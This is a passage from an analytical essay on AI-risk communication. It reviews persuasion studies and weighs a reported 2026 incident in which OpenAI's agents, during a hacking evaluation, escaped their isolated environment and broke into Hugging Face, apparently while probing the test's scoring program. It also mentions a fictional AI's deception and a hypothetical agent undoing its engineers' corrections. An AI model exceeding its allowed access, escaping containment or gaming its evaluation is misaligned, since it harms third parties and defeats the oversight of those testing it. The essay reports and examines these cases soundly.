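Stories about individual victims may have more effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people read a short text about a harm such as a deepfake or a biased facial recognition system. Every version raised concern, but the versions about one victim raised it more than the versions with statistics. The most compelling was an invented story about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. Readers who regard AI as a tool can still worry about that, because a person could have told it to design the poison. One commenter objected that raising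 concern is a poor goal unless readers also learn something true.

Only one of these studies involved Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and it tested a talk, not the story of Sable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after Soares spoke and answered questions. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity, if companies proceeded unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

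There was no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and an audience that starts at 50% contains few people who reject the framework. The difference between newcomers and experts is still interesting, because newcomers are most likely to be encountering these possibilities for the first time.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on other subjects. Participants wrote stories with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for attacks on satellites. Support for preventive policies rose by only 0.16 for science funding but by 0.54 for satellites. On science funding, people who already knew the subject hardly changed their attitudes. Writers of takeover stories could easily borrow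 this technique, and it would probably make the danger feel closer, but that feeling is not evidence that a takeover is likely.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when the agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to OpenAI's own report, it didn't trace the attack to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

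A novelist could have invented this incident, but nobody chose its outcome to suit a plot. The agents might have stayed where they were, and investigators could examine records that nobody had written for effect. The incident is therefore evidence in a way that Agent-4's deception is not.

The strength of this evidence depends on the claim. Suppose a reader thinks such an incident was 60% likely to have happened by now if capable agents sometimes exceed their authority to get a result, and 3% likely if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 20. For the claim that agents will acquire lasting goals and resist correction, the same reader might say 60% and 40%, a ratio of only 1.5, because agents that pursued only a test score could have done the same thing.

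The incident counts heavily against the belief that AI agents stay within the limits people set. It also weakens the belief that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, since they first have to notice. But OpenAI did contain the agents once it knew. The incident doesn't show whether a system would keep pursuing a goal after its task had ended, whether it would fight a serious attempt to retrain it, or whether a much more capable one would win. A sceptic can also reasonably point out that these agents were taking a hacking test, and ask how many other tests ran without trouble. Like Ellen's death in the basement, the incident shows what can happen but not how often.

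Campaigners have already put the Hugging Face break-in into a story. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the consultancy Engagious recommends a message that begins with present problems such as lost jobs, moves to the break-in as an emerging problem, and ends with future catastrophe. According to Engagious, this worked in focus groups with both conservatives and liberals. The order makes catastrophe feel like what happens next, but the first two steps are on record and the last is a forecast that depends on the disputed premises. A sceptic would learn much more about those premises from an agent that secretly undid its engineers' corrections, when no task or score gave it a reason to, than from another break-in.
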